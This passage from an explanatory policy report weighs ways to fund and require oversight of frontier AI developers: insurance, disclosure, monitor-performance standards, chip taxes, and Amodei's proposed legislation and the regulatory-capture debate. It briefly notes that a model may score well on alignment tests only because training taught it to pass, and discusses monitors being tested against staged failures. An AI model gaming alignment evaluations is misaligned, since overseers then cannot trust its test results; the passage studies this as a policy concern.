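Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money is available for victims and give insurers a reason to inspect a company's monitoring. Operators of American nuclear plants already have to carry it. But a realistic amount of cover would add little in the worst cases. Insurance of $100 billion would add about $100 million a year to the costs of the $500 billion developer described earlier, which has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Its owners would then bear 12% of the expected harm instead of 10%.

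Disclosure is cheaper and would help insurers, customers and courts. A company that published its coverage, its monitoring overhead and the share of staged failures its monitors catch would be much easier to judge than one that published only a policy. But companies control the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment.

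Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is too young for audits to mean much, and that companies don't yet make standardized claims that an auditor could check. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass. Companies may have to disclose the underlying evidence before strict standards are set, so that other researchers can develop better measures.

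Minimum requirements would apply even to firms that ignore lawsuits and publicity. Setting the minimum as a percentage of spending would be a bad choice, because companies could relabel other costs as oversight and the rule would penalize efficiency. For example, a rule requiring a monitoring overhead of 20% would have prohibited Anthropic's newer weapons filters, which are cheaper and more accurate than the old ones.

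Requiring results is better than requiring a level of spending. A regulator could require developers to monitor every agent with access to sensitive systems, and require the monitors to catch a set share of failures staged by outsiders. The tests would need to change often, since a developer could tune its monitors to last year's failures. The regulator would also need staff who understand the systems, and $15 million doesn't pay for many people with that expertise.

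Public money is best suited to research and independent testing, where each company has reason to wait for others to pay. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. A 1% tax on the roughly $180 billion that the five leading developers spend on computing each year would raise $1.8 billion, 120 times the US testing center's budget. The main objection to public funding is that it may replace money companies would have spent anyway. That objection is strongest for routine monitoring, whose cost developers can pass on to customers.

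### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), combined several of these ideas in an outline for US legislation in November. The outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

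The first three parts would require developers to pay for more oversight, though none of the parts sets a budget for it. The waiting period would delay developers and give evaluators time to find problems before the new model influenced its successor.

Amodei also believes that companies can raise standards without a law. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may spread practices that candidates can see, but it is less likely to improve a monitor that few people outside the company know about. Anthropic's own waiting period also suggests that voluntary action has limits. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law.

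Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that term for the November plan (*AI leaders beg*, 2026). Terry wrote in the conservative *National Review* that the plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

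Some people who want regulation have similar worries. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, responding to Amodei's earlier proposals in September, Noah (2026) supported new rules but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition.

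A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the fall gives the charge some support. It would have replaced parts of state law with federal rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the draft was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei replied to critics that Anthropic had also backed California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and had accepted commercial losses for safety.

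A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that supports it, so the details matter more than the motive. A fixed compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 0.04% of the budget of a developer that spends $47 billion, but 10% of the budget of a startup that spends $200 million. A law that applied only to the most capable models would spare most startups, while a rule for every developer would protect the largest ones from competition. The waiting period is harder to judge because it would slow the leading company first, but could also help preserve the current ranking if all the leading developers had to wait.

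Congress may soon have to decide such details. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that their leaders have called for legislation, though the White House may resist. The provision on who controls evaluators' findings is worth watching. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, and a law that let evaluators publish their conclusions without the company's consent would be hard to explain as a favor to the industry.
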